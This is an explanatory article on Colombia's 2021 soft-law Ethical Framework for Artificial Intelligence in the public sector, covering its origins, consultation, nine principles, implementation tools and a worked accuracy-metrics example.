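# Colombia's 2021 Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence

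## What is the framework, and how did it come about?

The Marco Ético para la Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia (Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Colombia, "the framework") is a guide to the ethical use of artificial intelligence, intended for public bodies. The office of Colombia's president published it in 2021, under President Iván Duque. The Consejería Presidencial para Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital ("the Consejería"), the president's advisory office for economic affairs and digital transformation, produced it. The framework contains nine principles, including transparency, privacy and human control, and a set of tools for putting them into practice.

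The framework is soft law, which means it is official guidance rather than a law or decree. *The Colombian case*, a paper by Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio, who had all worked on the framework, describes it as non-binding and confirms that an agency faces no sanction for disregarding it. The paper also cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which lists Colombia as the first Latin American country to adopt such a framework.

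### The order to write it

The framework began as a task in a policy plan. Colombia's Consejo Nacional de Política Económica y Social, or CONPES, is a council that advises the national government on economic and social policy. *Decreto 1869* of 2017 defines it as a collegiate body without legal personality, and *Análisis desde el Grupo CONPES del DNP al seguimiento* traces its origin to a 1958 law. The council approves numbered policy documents, which Colombians also call CONPES. A typical document diagnoses a problem and assigns tasks to named agencies, with start and end dates.

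It is not settled how binding these documents are. Lucía Camacho Gutiérrez (2022), in a study for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, also treats them as soft law, but with some practical force, because the government measures agencies against the targets and citizens can demand an account of progress. Herrera-Kit and Centeno (2025), who studied CONPES documents as policy instruments, leave the question open.

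On 8 November 2019, CONPES approved document 3975, the *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial*, a five-year plan with a budget of roughly 121.6 billion pesos. Most of the plan concerns digital technology in firms and government offices. It also sets out fourteen principles for AI, which lean heavily towards commerce. The first is to create an AI market in Colombia, and the second is to prioritise innovations that create markets.

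In the seventh item, on ethics, the council accepts that AI raises ethical challenges the state has to deal with, and names justice, freedom, non-discrimination, transparency, responsible design, security, privacy and the role of human rights, "among many others". The private sector and the country's scientific and academic experts were to help discuss and build these principles, but the council does not list civil society organisations among the participants.

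The assignment to design the framework is the first item under line of action 13. The ministry of information and communications technologies (the ICT ministry), together with the Presidency, had from January to November 2020 to design a "cross-cutting" ethical framework for the design, development, implementation and evaluation of AI systems in Colombia. It had to cover at least justice, transparency, freedom, responsibility, inclusion and human rights, a list that differs slightly from principle seven. The designers also had to follow the OECD's AI principles of May 2019, which Colombia had already signed up to, and treat the ethics of data, of algorithms and of people's conduct separately. They had to plan working groups with scientists and academics, and to give each principle specific mechanisms for fulfilling it, which is where the framework's tools come from.

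CONPES's closing recommendations addressed this request only to the ICT ministry, but the Consejería took the lead and missed the deadline by about eleven months.

### The 2020 draft and its case for soft law

The first text, *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Guío Español, 2020), appeared in August 2020. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, commissioned it for the Consejería from Armando Guío Español, a consultant to the bank and an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. One of its three reviewers was Víctor Manuel Muñoz, who also contributed to *The Colombian case*. Guío Español presented the text as a discussion document and an input to a "national conversation", and included a disclaimer that it was not the official opinion of the government or CAF.

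The 2020 draft covered companies as well as the state. Guío Español said this was to treat them equally and to avoid one sector handling AI by different standards from the other. He acknowledged that a text for everybody has to start from very broad principles and cannot specify who in each organisation should do what. He therefore expected each body, public or private, to write its own more specific framework afterwards.

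He also narrowed the subject in a way that now seems dated, writing that the discussion should stick to existing systems, meaning machine learning built for particular tasks. He thought debates about conscious machines or general AI belonged more to fiction and would distract from the data processing and algorithm design that already affected thousands of people.

Guío Español argued for starting with ethics rather than a law. In his view, discussing ethics lets a society reach some agreement on the limits it wants, and these limits disrupt innovation less than regulation does, so people can go on exploring the technology. As they do, evidence about its effects builds up and can later justify regulation or some other measure. He thought the ethical principles would probably become the foundation of later rules, and said that the ethical discussion therefore had regulatory implications from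 the start.

This order of events closely fits the 2019 policy. The third of its fourteen principles requires any regulation that affects AI to come with evidence that the state needs to intervene, so that rules do not hold back a competitive market without justification.

The middle step is the weakest, because somebody has to gather the evidence while the rules wait, and a voluntary guide is an unreliable way to gather it. Camacho Gutiérrez also points out that the draft's justification section mentions discrimination by AI in areas such as courts and policing, but gives no concrete case of a system then in use in Colombia and doesn't explain what was wrong with existing legal limits that an ethical framework would fix. Later versions drop this section, so the fullest case for starting with voluntary guidance is in the discussion draft, not in the text the government adopted.

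Muñoz and colleagues argue that soft law is procedurally simpler, can adapt as the technology changes, and makes organisations less afraid to use AI because it carries no sanctions. But they also give reasons not to rely on it. They cite a study by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, that found no evidence that a code of ethics influences software developers' decisions, and they warn of "ethics washing", where principles multiply while unethical uses continue. *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio* (2023), a work of Colombian legal scholarship, reaches the opposite conclusion from theirs and, as its title indicates, argues for a mandatory framework.

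### From draft to final text

The framework is hard to date because the government left versions of it on three websites without recording what had changed between them. Camacho Gutiérrez traced the sequence from a draft of August 2020, through a text with May 2021 on its cover that the ministry of science, technology and innovation posted on 11 June 2021, to the definitive version of October 2021. The framework is also sometimes dated March 2021. That date may belong to an earlier copy of the 2021 text, since her footnotes label the copy on the Presidency's site "version 1" and the one on the ministry's site "version 2". The Australian National University's library holds an English translation, the Consejería Presidencial para Asuntos Económicos' *Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Colombia* (2020), which must be a translation of the draft, given its date.

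Guío Español also wrote the final text, with Elena Tamayo, P. Gómez and M. Mujica. Revisions seem to have stopped in October 2021. The Presidency later published a separate ethics guide for public bodies, *Uso responsable de la IA*, written by a different team.

The framework's intended audience narrowed between the draft and the final text. Guío Español had written the draft for both the public and private sectors, but Muñoz and colleagues describe the finished framework as an answer to the need for a guide to ethical AI in the public sector. They expect that the guide will gain credibility once the state uses it, and that private firms will then adopt ethical guides "in a second instance". This hope that firms will follow the state's example is much weaker than the draft's aim of a common standard for both sectors. It is also much weaker than the assignment in CONPES 3975, which covered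 AI systems in the country without distinguishing between public and private ones.

### Did a presidential directive make it binding?

One official instrument might have given the principles some force. On 15 March 2021 Duque signed the Presidencia de la República's *Directiva Presidencial 03 de 2021* (2021), a set of instructions on cloud services, AI, digital security and data management. Point 2.7 tells agencies to formulate and develop AI projects in compliance with "the ethical recommendations and principles" on the subject. Other points require them to report progress on AI projects in their annual accountability reports, tell citizens when they are implementing an AI system and why, manage risks at each stage of a system's life, and document their decisions.

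So an agency of the national executive that ignored AI ethics entirely would be ignoring an instruction from the president. But the directive gives little support to the framework itself. It does not mention the framework, whose final text was still seven months away, and an agency could plausibly satisfy point 2.7 by following the OECD's principles instead. The directive is addressed only to national executive bodies; local governments, the legislature and the courts are invited to adopt the same guidelines.

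The text also requires less of agencies on AI than on cloud services and digital security, for which they had six months to produce an implementation plan. The AI section sets no deadline and requires no plan. The public had no say in the text. When Karisma asked about this, the government replied that an instrument of this legal rank did not require prior publication or comments.

### The consultation

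Muñoz and colleagues describe the framework's development as "collaborative governance", in which the state and outside groups define both the goal and the means together. In their account, the government wrote a first draft after studying efforts elsewhere, then arranged round tables where international organisations, NGOs, companies, students and university leaders could comment. At one, companies told regulators where certain tools might hinder innovation. At another, universities pressed for ethics in AI curricula. The conclusions from each table, they write, went into the final framework.

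Guío had written the draft and co-written the final text, Tamayo was another co-author, and Muñoz had reviewed the draft, so they were not neutral observers. Muñoz had also served as the president's high counsellor for digital transformation before running the Presidency's administrative department.

Karisma's study is the main counterweight, but its author also had a stake, since Karisma took part in the consultations and says its experience matched that of the people it interviewed. The study does describe its method openly. Camacho Gutiérrez compared the government's 2017 guide to public consultation with what happened for seven soft-law documents on AI. The guide asks agencies to publish a timetable, identify interested groups, promote participation and respond to submissions. She used official web pages, replies to information requests, and a search of the government's single consultation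 portal, where none of the seven appeared. For participants' views, she used press and academic writing, the spreadsheets in which the government answered comments, and twelve interviews with people from universities, companies, civil society and one government body. Twelve interviews are too few to measure opinion, but the findings from documents do not depend on them.

The dates of the consultation on the framework are unclear. In reply to an information request, the Presidency said it ran from 20 August to 7 October 2020, but the consultation's web page later showed a closing date of 11 June 2021, with no record of who had changed it or when. The October date seems to be the real end of the first round, because the file containing the government's replies has "201009" in its name, which reads as 9 October 2020. On 11 June 2021, the science ministry also posted the May text and opened its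 own consultation. Camacho Gutiérrez could not establish whether two agencies were running separate consultations on the same document, and found no answer in the final text.

The first round drew at least 273 comments from government, business, universities, civil society and individual citizens. She found no comparable figure for the second version. Commenters had to work from a scanned image, so they could not search or copy the text. Officials replied in a spreadsheet that mixed comments on the framework with comments on a different draft, about regulatory test environments for AI. One participant told her that "an Excel is not dialogue". In their replies, officials thanked people, accepted some points, rejected others and defended the text, but they did not analyse which comments had led to changes.

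Several commenters raised fundamental concerns about the document. One asked exactly which problems of AI the principles could solve, and through what policy actions. Another objected that a single consultant had prepared the draft for an international financial institution, under the supervision of officials, and called the result a monologue. A robotics centre wanted Colombian society itself to choose the principles according to its needs.

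Six round tables took place, according to both accounts. The final text lists the education ministry, CAF, the Berkman Klein Center, a higher-education innovation laboratory called Co-Lab and the Inter-American Development Bank's fAIr LAC programme among those leading them. Officials published no dates, methods or participant lists for the individual sessions, and most of their summaries were very short. The exception is the Berkman Klein session, which had more than 25 experts and a detailed report in English. Only one of Karisma's twelve interviewees had attended a round table, and it was that same session, by closed invitation.

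Karisma concludes that consultation on the seven documents consisted, in most cases, of inviting written comments. That is slightly too harsh for this framework, which also had six round tables, but it fairly describes what was open to people without an invitation. The study does not rule out that the comments had an effect. Camacho Gutiérrez says that tracing it would take further research, comparing the versions against each contribution.

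Muñoz and colleagues do not provide that tracing either. They come closest when they report that universities asked for ethics teaching and that the framework recommends strategies for education and research in AI ethics, but they do not show that the request led to the recommendation. Readers therefore have only their word that the tables' conclusions went into the final text. The government had been warned about this sort of gap in 2014, when another CONPES document, number 3816, found that no guideline required agencies to respond to comments and that this discouraged people from taking part.

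## What do its principles require of a public body?

The principles impose no legal requirements on a public body because the framework is soft law, but their demands are still substantial. Guío Español used "must" in most of the 2020 draft's rules, and a few are outright bans.

The final text has nine principles, one fewer than the draft, because it combines transparency and explanation. The copy that Sergio Arboleda University posted in 2021 is the draft, despite its date. The nine names in the table come from Muñoz and colleagues. The rules beside them and the more detailed wording of each principle come from the draft. Officials kept revising the text for another year, so the final version may differ in places.

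| Principle in the final text | Main rule in the 2020 draft |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explanation | Give full information about a system's design, workings and effects, in a form that affected people can understand |
| Privacy | Do not use information that people have not authorised, and do not profile them |
| Human control | Keep people in full control of decisions, at least at first |
| Security | Do not harm anyone's physical or mental health |
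| Responsibility | Answer for a system's results and for the harm it causes |
| Non-discrimination | Produce no results that damage a group's welfare or limit the rights of historically marginalised people |
| Inclusion | Involve historically marginalised people in designing, building, using and evaluating systems |
| Prevailing rights of children and adolescents | Never deploy a system that works against children's best interests |
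| Social benefit | Deploy only systems tied to a clear and determinable social benefit |

Little of this list is original. Guío Español thought it would be inefficient for Colombia to start from zero, so he worked from a January 2020 survey of AI principles around the world by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. That survey already treated transparency and explanation as one theme, so merging them in the final text brought Colombia's list back in line with it. Inclusion, children's rights and social benefit are not among the survey's main themes as he lists them.

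### Three readings of each principle

The framework's structure comes from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo. In 2016 they defined data ethics as a branch of ethics that studies moral problems related to data, algorithms (including machine learning and robots) and the practices around them, such as programming, hacking and professional codes. Guío Español chose this approach because it lets people argue about concrete judgments and existing technology. It also matched the three-way split that CONPES 3975 had asked for. According to Muñoz and colleagues, the final text keeps the three dimensions. They think these dimensions show how the principles apply to organisations that deploy AI as well as those that design it.

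Transparency shows how this works. The draft's general rule is openness about a system's design, operation and impact.

- **Data.** A public body discloses where its data came from, what the data are like and what it will use them for, especially if they are personal. This covers training data too, including how the body collected, classified and processed them.
- **Algorithms.** It discloses the criteria that lead the model to its results, what goes in and what comes out, how accurate the system is, and its false positives and false negatives.
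- **Practices.** It gives full information about the people who designed and built the system and what they were trying to achieve, and it publishes any conduct manuals they work under. Whoever deploys AI should favour open-source systems, particularly in the state.

The division helps a public body that buys its software, because the body may know little about the algorithm but can still tell people where its own records came from and who is running the project.

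Some of the duties are specific. Under the principle of inclusion, as applied to practices, Colombia should lead efforts against AI systems that cast women as personal assistants serving consumers, and genderless systems are "desirable". Other duties are so general that an agency would struggle to know whether it had complied. For example, the principle of human control, as applied to data, requires only that people set the criteria for collecting and processing data.

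### Full human control, for now

The principle of human control applies to any system that makes decisions with some autonomy. In the first stage, people keep total control, so the system can make suggestions but a person decides (human-in-the-loop). Once the technology has matured in Colombia, systems may act with more autonomy while people remain able to intervene, especially when results go wrong, which the draft calls human-over-the-loop. The transition must take account of social effects, above all on jobs.

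The first stage rules out a lot of ordinary automation. Algorithms may guide a decision but may not act on their own. A public body may not use AI to deal with citizens without a human in control, and a chatbot must let a person step in at any moment. Taken literally, these rules would prevent an agency from leaving a chatbot unattended overnight or letting software approve routine applications that meet every condition.

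Guío Español did not say how to judge when the technology is mature enough to relax this principle, or who should decide. The principle also ties maturity to the country instead of to the particular system, so a new and badly tested system could benefit from the good record of older ones. Two other principles reduce this risk because their rules do not lapse when the technology matures. Under security, only humans may take decisions that put someone's life or physical integrity at risk, with health and national security given as examples. Under non-discrimination, only humans may take decisions that limit the rights of historically marginalised groups, and only as far as human rights law allows.

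A second gap is that the framework does not specify what the person in control has to do. An official who approves every recommendation within seconds would arguably satisfy the wording. Muñoz and colleagues nevertheless call human control an "actionable" principle, meaning one with a method attached, because the framework backs it with a public register of algorithms. They admit that some of the other principles have no such method. But citizens can only learn from the register that a system exists and what the agency reports about it. The register does not verify whether officials ever overrule the system. A binding duty may yet come from legislation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bill introduced in July 2026 would require human oversight of high-risk systems.

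### Who answers for harm?

Under the responsibility principle, designers, developers and deployers are jointly and severally liable (*solidaridad*) for harm that a system does to a person, unless someone sufficiently shows that only one of them is responsible. This favours the injured person, who would not have to work out whether the fault lay in the code or in how an agency used it.

The detailed readings do not fit this rule very well. For data, every entity that collects or processes the information is responsible, and "in no case" may responsibility fall on one alone, which removes the exception. For algorithms, the designers are responsible for the results and the criteria behind them, but only until deployment. After that, whoever uses the system and makes decisions with it is responsible for the results. So if a welfare agency bought a faulty system that wrongly cut off someone's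 payments, the agency and supplier would share responsibility under the general rule, but under the algorithm rule it would fall on the agency.

A voluntary guide cannot create legal liability. *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio* makes this its main complaint, describing the framework as advanced for its time but too weak in demanding compliance. The article calls on Congress to pass an ethics code with sanctions and to settle liability for damage. It also proposes the useful concept of a "defective algorithm", which produces results contrary to the Constitution and the law even if it is technically well built.

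The article is right about the framework but overstates the gap when it describes a total absence of rules. It also expects people to judge the harm algorithms cause under existing laws or future reforms, and it cites the constitutional duty of everyone in Colombia to obey the Constitution. A person harmed by an agency's software therefore has some law to rely on, but not the framework's version of joint liability.

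The only real answer in the 2020 draft is that regulation was expected to follow. In the meantime, an agency could partly enforce the principle through its contracts. Under the practices reading, organisations should divide responsibilities clearly along the chain of production and restrict agreements that limit liability. An agency that followed this would refuse a supplier's standard clause excluding responsibility for errors.

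### Social benefit and children's data

The draft's most categorical ban comes under the principle of social benefit: systems that pursue any other kind of end "must not" operate in the public sector. The state should also discourage them elsewhere. A public body must show how its expected results relate to a socially recognised purpose.

The definition of social benefit undoes much of this requirement. Guío Español counted lower costs, higher productivity and easier delivery of public services as social benefits, and almost any government software project could claim one of them. In the same draft, he worried that the pandemic might have sped up automation in ways that harmed Colombian workers. Yet a system that replaced clerks would qualify by lowering costs, and the principle does not require an agency to weigh the lost jobs against the savings.

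The privacy principle generally allows a public body to use adults' personal data with authorisation if it states the purpose. The children's principle allows it to use the data of children and adolescents only in activities related to their best interests, so a parent's authorisation alone would not be enough. If an algorithm affects children's development or welfare, they must be able to understand its design. If a system is part of children's own activities, they should have a way to take part and to assess its effects.

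One of the draft's examples is a good test of both principles. The provincial government of Salta, in Argentina, worked with Microsoft on a system to predict teenage pregnancy and school dropout, and gathered data on 200,000 people in vulnerable communities. Activists said that the system violated privacy and did nothing about the causes of the problem. Yet preventing dropout is clearly a social benefit, and an official could plausibly say that the data use related to teenagers' best interests. Neither principle would have blocked the project at the outset, so objections would have had to rely on privacy and non-discrimination.

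### Where the principles conflict

The draft's transparency rule makes an exception for disclosure that would compromise the confidentiality of a business model or an innovation in a way that opens it to unauthorised use. The exception is fair for a company, but for a public body it could defeat the rule, since a supplier can describe almost any detail of its model as confidential and the principle doesn't specify who judges the claim. The best answer in the draft is its preference for open-source systems, but this is not a requirement and only helps before the purchase.

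The risk is real in the region. Guío Español describes how Uruguay's government bought PredPol, a crime-prediction program, and calls the case problematic because of its low transparency and because it could reinforce discrimination. The interior ministry replaced the program in under three years with statistical tools built by its own staff, which it found more useful.

The draft acknowledges that its explanation principle is in tension with "black box" models, where even the developers cannot fully follow how the system reaches a result. Its solution is for the organisation to explain in plain terms how such systems work, why they are called black boxes and what that implies, and in every case to be clear about the system's aims.

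This is honest, but someone refused a benefit would get a general explanation of machine learning instead of the reason for the refusal. The principle does not tell agencies to avoid opaque models for important decisions. Colombia's Constitutional Court went further with PretorIA, a system that helps it select legal claims for review. According to the OECD's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, a regional study with CAF, the court made explainability a top priority because the system could influence judicial outcomes.

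The framework's privacy and non-discrimination principles conflict. Under the non-discrimination principle, a public body should track how sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation affect a system's errors. Under the privacy principle, it should limit personal information and avoid basing decisions on people's private characteristics. But an agency cannot find out whether its software wrongly rejects more gay applicants unless it knows which applicants are gay.

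The draft's privacy principle allows a system the personal information it needs to function properly and to avoid false positives and negatives. Although the draft does not say so explicitly, an agency could therefore hold such data to check for errors while keeping them out of the decision itself. It would still need people's authorisation, and those who most fear discrimination may be the least willing to give it.

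The principles themselves have no general ranking for cases like these. Only the children's principle has priority in its name.

### An example: interviews with adoptive families

The Instituto Colombiano de Bienestar Familiar, the national child-welfare institute, handles adoptions. Muñoz and colleagues report that it uses an AI system in the interviews where its psychosocial teams assess whether a family or individual is suitable to adopt. They offer this as an example of AI for social benefit, citing a government dashboard entry named "ICBF ADA".

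Their one-sentence account establishes only that human teams conduct the interviews and that AI has some part in the process. It does not specify whether the software transcribes answers, flags some of them for attention or scores the applicants, what data it was trained on, or how often it is wrong. The discussion below therefore describes what the 2020 draft's principles would require of such a system, and is not evidence that the institute met or broke any of them.

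How *human control* applies depends on what the software does, which is the missing detail. If it only transcribes, it has no autonomy in the decision and the principle hardly applies. If it produces a score, the psychosocial team must remain free to disregard it and may use it only as a guide. Read sensibly, the principle would also require the team to form its own view before seeing the score, though the draft does not go that far.

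*Non-discrimination* would require the institute to examine its data before using them. If the system learned from past approvals, and earlier interviewers had been harder on Indigenous applicants or applicants with disabilities, it could learn to be harder on them too while appearing neutral. Even a transcription tool could violate the principle if it made more errors with some regional accents than with others. The institute should compare errors across the six characteristics, involve a diverse group in the design, and consider ways to withdraw the system immediately if it discriminates.

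The principle of *children's rights* shifts attention from the adult applicants, whom the software assesses, to the child, who has the most at stake. A wrong approval could place a child with an unsuitable family, and a wrong rejection could leave a child waiting longer for a suitable one. The institute could not judge whether the system served children's best interests from an accuracy figure that treats both mistakes alike. It could probably justify using children's records to find them a good home, since that relates directly to their interests, but reusing them to train an unrelated product would be much harder to defend.

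Fairness to adoption applicants and priority for children usually require the same thing, because excluding good families out of prejudice also harms the children they might have adopted. When the two conflict, the name of the children's principle suggests that the child comes first.

### Comparison with the OECD's principles

The framework's designers had to follow five OECD principles: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD study finds that Colombia's framework explicitly touches on all five and calls it a good example in the region. It also notes Colombia's emphasis on specific protection for children and adolescents. The study's box on Colombia lists ten principles and cites the 2020 text, so this assessment rests at least partly on the draft,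 although the box also gives 12 October 2021 as the launch date of the final version.

The draft matches the OECD's principles less closely in the details. The OECD wants people to understand AI-based outcomes so that they can challenge them. The draft's principles let people correct mistaken personal data but give them no clear way to contest a decision that used correct data badly. The OECD's first principle also covers benefit to the planet, while the draft's social benefit principle does not mention the environment. Chile's approach did include environmental sustainability, as the OECD points out. Later guidance for the Colombian state also includes sustainability, which is one of the six principles listed in OlarteMoure's *Use of artificial intelligence in the Colombian public sector* (2026).

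The OECD found that Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay were the only countries in the region to have written accountability into their national AI strategies or principles. In most cases, there was no clear evidence that anyone had put it into practice.

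## What tools does it offer for applying the principles?

In the 2020 draft, Guío Español listed fifteen tools for putting the principles into practice, most of them borrowed from governments and researchers abroad. Muñoz and colleagues count eight in the final text, seven from the draft plus a public register of algorithms modelled on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki. They describe three more of the draft's tools as recommendations to the government and don't mention the other five.

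Guío and Tamayo co-wrote the final text, so their paper is good evidence of what it contains. A tool's absence from the paper is weaker evidence that it was dropped, because they were summarising the framework. In the table below, the descriptions come from the draft, except for the register's, and the last column comes from their paper.

| Tool | What it involves | Status in the final text |
|---|---|---|
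| Algorithm assessment | Reviewing which algorithms public bodies use and what checks apply | Kept |
| Algorithm auditing | Testing how an algorithm behaves, for example towards women | Not mentioned |
| Data cleaning | Finding and correcting errors in data | Kept |
| Smart explanation | Explaining a system when the benefit exceeds the cost | Kept |
| Legitimacy assessment | Checking that a system's procedure and results are defensible | Kept |
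| Reliable system design | Building and testing for accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Recommendation |
| Risk management | Rating the probability and severity of harm | Kept |
| Differential privacy | Publishing statistics without exposing individuals | Not mentioned |
| Codes of conduct | Setting rules for people who build and use AI | Kept |
| Ethics education and research | Teaching AI ethics and funding work on it | Recommendation |
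| Privacy impact assessment | Finding privacy risks before using personal data | Kept |
| Ethical "litmus test" | Asking staff whether they would accept this use of a relative's data | Not mentioned |
| Personal data stores | Letting people control their data through a third party | Not mentioned |
| Business ethics and human rights | Strengthening companies' programmes | Recommendation |
| Governance models | Assigning responsibility for AI inside an organisation | Not mentioned |
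| Algorithm register | Publishing what public bodies report about their AI systems | Added |

Some of these changes fit the move from a text for everybody to a guide for public bodies. A ministry can hardly use a company ethics programme, for instance. The removal of differential privacy is harder to explain. With this technique, a state that holds sensitive files on millions of people can release statistics that would look almost the same whether or not any one person's record was in the database.

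### Algorithm assessment

Algorithm assessment applies to more of the principles than any other practical tool. The OECD's chart of the draft framework links it to all ten of the draft's principles, auditing to four, and personal data stores to one.

The model is a 2018 review by Stats New Zealand, the country's statistics agency. Government agencies reported the algorithms they used. Using existing national principles for the safe use of data, the reviewers assessed how clearly each agency described its algorithms, how the algorithms affected decisions and what checks applied. They published the results with recommendations, partly so that citizens would know what their government was doing.

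The review Guío Español describes found that some agencies described their algorithms well, but practice varied across government. Descriptions most needed improvement where a decision was partly automatic or had a significant effect on people. Most agencies had no formal process for reviewing algorithms during development and use, and relied on individual staff to do it. Most also expected to adopt AI later, which would make their decisions harder to explain. He wanted Colombia to consider similar reviews so that the government could continuously track its AI projects and how they applied the principles.

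The New Zealand review differs from an algorithmic impact assessment, despite the similar name. An impact assessment is used to determine, before a single system is deployed, whom it could harm, how badly, and whether the agency should go ahead. The New Zealand review covered algorithms already in use across many agencies and produced general recommendations. A government could do such a review well and still discover a harmful system only after it had been refusing people benefits for a year.

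The draft separately lists a privacy impact assessment, in which the agency identifies and reduces a project's privacy risks before it starts processing the information. This assessment covers only personal data. The draft contains no procedure for it but refers to guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, according to which European law would very probably require such an assessment for large-scale analysis of personal data. Passing the assessment is weak evidence that a system makes good decisions, since a fraud detector could use only authorised data, store them securely and still flag the wrong people.

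The final text seems to have changed what algorithm assessment means. According to Muñoz and colleagues, each public body is expected to use it to map how far "a particular AI system" applies the principles. That is closer to an impact assessment because it covers one system at a time, but they do not mention any requirement to do it before deployment, and the agency would be reviewing its own work. It also no longer compares agencies, which is how the New Zealanders found that practice was so uneven. The register could restore some of that comparison if agencies filled it in properly.

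### Auditing and data cleaning

Auditing would have provided an outside check. An auditor first decides which behaviour an algorithm should avoid, then looks for it in a controlled experiment, for example by measuring whether a service treats men and women differently. Guío Español took this account from the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who complained that audits had mostly been isolated efforts by academics and journalists, often in breach of the company's terms of service. They wanted audits to be systematic, continuous and legal. When Guío Español wrote, the French parliament was still discussing a national platform for auditing algorithms, especially the government's own.

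He did not propose who should audit Colombian agencies. If the final text did drop auditing, that is the most serious loss on the list, because the remaining tools mostly rely on agencies to examine themselves. Auditing may partly survive in the codes of conduct, since the draft lists it among the subjects every code should cover.

Data cleaning, which the final text keeps, is meant to limit both errors and prejudice in the data behind a system. The draft's procedure has six steps:

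1. Record errors and watch for patterns in where they come from.
2. Standardise how data enter the system.
3. Check the accuracy of the cleaned database.
4. Search for duplicates.
5. Add information from reliable outside sources.
6. Explain the new process to the team so that the data stay clean.

These steps come from a blog post by Geotab, a vehicle-tracking company. The benefits listed for the last step in the draft include better customer segmentation and better-targeted messages to "prospects", which are marketing goals and out of place in an ethics guide. Adding outside data is also hard to reconcile with the draft's own privacy principle, since people may not have authorised that use.

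More seriously, the procedure barely addresses prejudice. If inspectors had mostly investigated poor neighbourhoods, a system trained on their fraud records could learn to treat poverty as a sign of fraud, even if the records had no duplicates or typing errors.

The national child-welfare institute (ICBF) handled this much better in its own guide, *Guía ética para la implementación de algoritmos analíticos* (2022), which lists the framework among its references. ICBF's analysts have to check how the records break down by age, sex, ethnic group and region, then work out with subject experts why any group is over- or under-represented. They collect more data or give some records more weight only after that.

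### Smart explanation and the legitimacy test

Under "smart explanation", an organisation explains a system only where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The idea comes from Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz, who argued in 2017 that requiring every AI system to explain every decision would make systems less efficient and push designers towards results that are easy to explain but inadequate. For example, they considered it pointless to require a toaster to explain why the bread is ready. For loans, however, society may accept a less accurate system if people can check that it does not discriminate. They thought existing social norms about when people owe each other an explanation should also apply to AI, and that governments should revisit the matter as they learn more about the actual drawbacks of requiring explanations.

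A cost-benefit test for explanations is reasonable for household appliances, but in a public body the agency pays for the explanation while the citizen gets most of the benefit. The agency therefore has a motive to find the cost too high. The draft does not specify who does the calculation or how someone could challenge it. A simple fix would be to presume that any decision affecting a person's rights or income deserves an explanation, and to apply the cost-benefit test only to other decisions.

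ICBF went further, under the heading "interpretability always and everywhere". Its teams may use machine learning only when no other method gives better results. They must also test each model with all of its variables, then with the most important 75%, 50% and 25%, and prefer the version that explains the most with the fewest variables. This takes some extra work at the design stage but makes later explanations much easier. Comparing the effort involved case by case tends to miss that possibility.

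The legitimacy test comes from the World Wide Web Foundation, a digital rights organisation. A body is supposed to complete the test's four steps before deploying a system. The test's procedural requirements are that the body can explain how the system works and trace who was responsible for each part of its design and development. Its requirements for results are that the system is fair and non-discriminatory, and that the body can determine and minimise the effect of false positives and false negatives.

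Of the tools kept in the final text, this one comes closest to a full check of a single system before it goes live. It also reveals a gap in smart explanation, because an agency that decides an explanation is too expensive may struggle to show that its procedure is explainable, and the draft does not specify which tool prevails.

### Measuring accuracy

Guío Español is firmest about two accuracy measures, the confusion matrix and the F1 score, which he makes mandatory before anyone deploys AI in Colombia. A confusion matrix is a table that compares a system's answers with the correct answers. The F1 score condenses part of that table into one number between 0 and 1.

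In a hypothetical example, a welfare agency tests a fraud detector on 1,000 old benefit claims, 100 of which it knows were fraudulent. The system flags 120 claims, and 80 of those are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The agency can calculate four figures from this:

- Accuracy is the share of all claims that the system got right: (80 + 860) ÷ 1,000 = 94%.
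- Precision is the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent: 80 ÷ 120 = 67%.
- Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that the system caught: 80 ÷ 100 = 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73.

The 94% accuracy is only four points higher than a program would score if it never flagged anybody, because 90% of the claims are honest. That program's F1 would be zero, so there was good reason to ask for more than accuracy, especially when an agency is looking for something rare.

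The 900 honest claimants might fall into two groups of 450, such as residents of two regions, with the system wrongly flagging 10 people in the first group (2.2%) and 30 in the second (6.7%). An honest person in the second group would be three times as likely to be flagged, but every figure above would stay the same. An agency could therefore comply with the draft's mandatory measures without noticing the disparity. It would find out only if it also followed the non-discrimination principle and broke the errors down by group.

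F1 is also limited because it gives precision and recall equal weight. A missed fraud costs the state money, while a wrongly stopped payment may leave a family unable to buy food. The draft does include advice from David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, to weigh some errors more heavily than others. But the draft sets no minimum score, so an agency could calculate an F1 of 0.3 and deploy the system anyway.

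Many systems give each claim a probability of fraud, and much also depends on the probability at which officials choose to flag it. fAIr LAC's *Lista de verificación de IA robusta y responsable* (2022), a checklist from the Inter-American Development Bank's programme, treats arbitrary cut-off points as a problem and favours systems that give probabilities, so that decision-makers can take the uncertainty into account. ICBF tells its teams not to adopt 50% as an absolute rule and to decide how many false negatives they can tolerate.

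The institute's guide also deals with the two-group problem. One of its definitions of fairness requires similar error rates in each group. The invented system would fail this test, and the remedy is to choose a different cut-off for each group. Another definition requires that changing a person's ethnic group not change the prediction. The two definitions can conflict, because with separate cut-offs the same probability could lead to a flag in one group and not in the other. Under the guide, each project's team must choose which definition to use.

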